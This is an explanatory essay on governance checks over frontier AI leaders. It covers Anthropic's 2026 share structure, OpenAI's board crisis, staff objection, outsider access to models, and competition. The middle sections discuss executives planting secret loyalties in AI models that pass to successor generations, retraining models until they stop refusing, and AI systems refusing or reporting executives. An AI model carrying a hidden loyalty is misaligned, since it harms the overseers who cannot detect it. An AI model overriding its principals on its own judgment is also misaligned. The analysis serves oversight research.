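A company can try to bind its leaders through its voting rules. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with an unusual structure, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. But a single share, held by a separate company that belongs to the founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

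| Who votes | What they decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Who fills four of the seven board seats | It doesn't manage the company or set its strategy |
| The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the general vote | They can't win a vote that the founders oppose |
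| Other employees | A few specified matters | They have no general vote through their special shares |

No Anthropic founder can use the special share alone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that its votes follow the split among public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. The founders would keep their majority even if the company sold more stock or they gave away nearly all their own shares. This protects the company from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but does much less to protect it from its founders.

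If Anthropic's chief executive wanted to remove the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the decision to release a model, the trust couldn't forbid it. The trustees have no authority over daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The directors they had elected would have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, or the trustees would have to replace those directors first. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board about releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier also called the choice of trustees a gamble on their character, and the founders helped choose the first ones.

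The trust may not have final authority over its own powers, either. Under the terms described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to increase over time as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new rules to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees are an important part of the protection, which might weaken if AI replaced most of them.

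Even a board with a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressured the board, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The episode showed that a board needs the people who run the company to accept its decisions. It didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because a later review found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety.

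Under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. A chief executive who wanted to end this arrangement would have to deal with the attorney general as well as the board. But many directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so they would have to act against a company they help run. The safety committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board.

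### When leaders no longer need their staff

Staff can check a leader by refusing an order, resigning or speaking out. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey, and the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal helped cause an outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later. At OpenAI, staff used the same kind of power to bring a leader back. Employees check a leader only when they disagree with the leader, and in a company they may also own shares that would lose value if the work stopped.

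Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making it easier for staff to object. A panel from outside the objector's chain of command would review each complaint, a representative could speak for objectors who want to stay anonymous, and objectors could appeal. Current American law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. These measures would help when managers have misunderstood a danger. A leader who understands the danger and wants to go ahead anyway can ignore the panel, but may still fear that the objector will tell the press.

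Staff can also check a leader because the leader needs their labour. Suppose an executive needs 20 engineers to plant a secret loyalty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will expose it. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if AI does most of the work and the executive needs only two engineers, and if AI does all of it, no one else has to know about the plan.

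Forethought worries most that an executive could replace the staff with obedient AI systems and tell them to give the next generation a secret loyalty, which that generation would then pass on to its successors. This may begin without any plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers ask for a new AI system to follow ethical rules as well as the law, and managers refuse because the ethical rules would reduce productivity. The company then has a workforce that will carry out any legal order, and planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

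Forethought proposes separating duties, with people still in charge of each stage, to stop the leadership from overruling the checks. This works only if those people can understand what the AI systems in their stage are doing. Otherwise, they may approve whatever reaches them. Keeping people involved also sacrifices more speed as AI gets faster, because the systems spend a growing share of their time waiting for human approval. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board limit what automated researchers may do and require more oversight as they speed up the work, but a leader in a hurry would probably try to relax these rules first.

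### Could AI systems refuse?

AI systems that take over people's work might also refuse the orders those people would have refused. Forethought recommends training research systems not to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. In a company, they should also refuse to help executives weaken oversight by the board or shareholders. Some systems could report such requests to independent people outside the leadership.

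Many requests that look suspicious are legitimate. Lamerton and Roger had to plant secret loyalties in models to test whether auditors could detect them. Evaluators may need a version of a model without safeguards to measure how dangerous it could be. An executive with bad intentions could ask for the same things, or divide the work into small tasks that each look harmless. A model that refused all such requests would block important safety research, but if it accepted them once several people had signed off, the check would again depend on who those people were.

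The rules will be unclear in some cases, and someone has to settle what they mean. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power. If it obeys a committee, the committee could use the AI to take over. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought most firmly recommends testing both the rules and the models beforehand on a very large number of strange and controversial cases.

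A leader could also retrain the AI until it stops refusing. Refusal is therefore useful mainly when someone else controls the last stage of training and can confirm that nobody has changed the model since. Even without these safeguards, refusal could delay a leader who wanted to act quickly, and the retraining might leave a record for others to find.

### Outsiders with nearly equal models

People outside the project would have a better chance of resisting its leader if they had AI of similar ability. Forethought suggests giving trusted outsiders the same access to strategic AI as the head of state and the project's executives. These outsiders could include auditors, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments. They could use the AI to work out what the leadership was planning, or to search new models for hidden loyalties. Forethought would restrict access to military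 abilities more tightly, but have several government bodies supervise them.

The project's leader can cut off outsiders within minutes if they use its models over the internet. Giving them their own copies of the weights makes their access hard to take away, but it also gives thieves more places to attack. Even with equal models, outsiders have less power if the project has a thousand times as much computing power to run them. A copy from the project may also contain the loyalty that the outsiders are trying to detect.

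The leader could also let everyone keep the current model while secretly training a better one. To prevent this, outsiders would need to know how the project uses its computing power, so they could ask about any large unreported training run. Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought also suggests letting many companies adapt and sell access to the project's models. These companies would lose money if the leader withdrew the models, so they would have a reason to complain. This would restore some of the pressure that rivals create, though the project would still control the supply.

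### Rivals can disappear too

Competition between companies is not a permanent safeguard either. One company can buy another, or several can come to depend on the same government. The pressure that the Foundation for American Innovation describes could influence every American developer at once, much as one chief executive could influence two teams. A government might also end the competition. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to take control of the chips needed for frontier training by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. People disagree about whether this would be feasible without the approval of Congress or the courts.

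Abolishing an internal check is usually easier than eliminating a rival. A chief executive could end an audit team's veto in one private meeting. To merge with a competitor, the executive would have to persuade its owners and perhaps regulators, and people would have months to object. A president who took over several companies would probably face lawsuits and resignations, and the public would at least know that something had changed.

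A single project could also form without anyone deciding to create one. Forethought expects that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals. That company could become the single project before anyone had passed a law to govern it, and its leaders would then face only the checks already in place.
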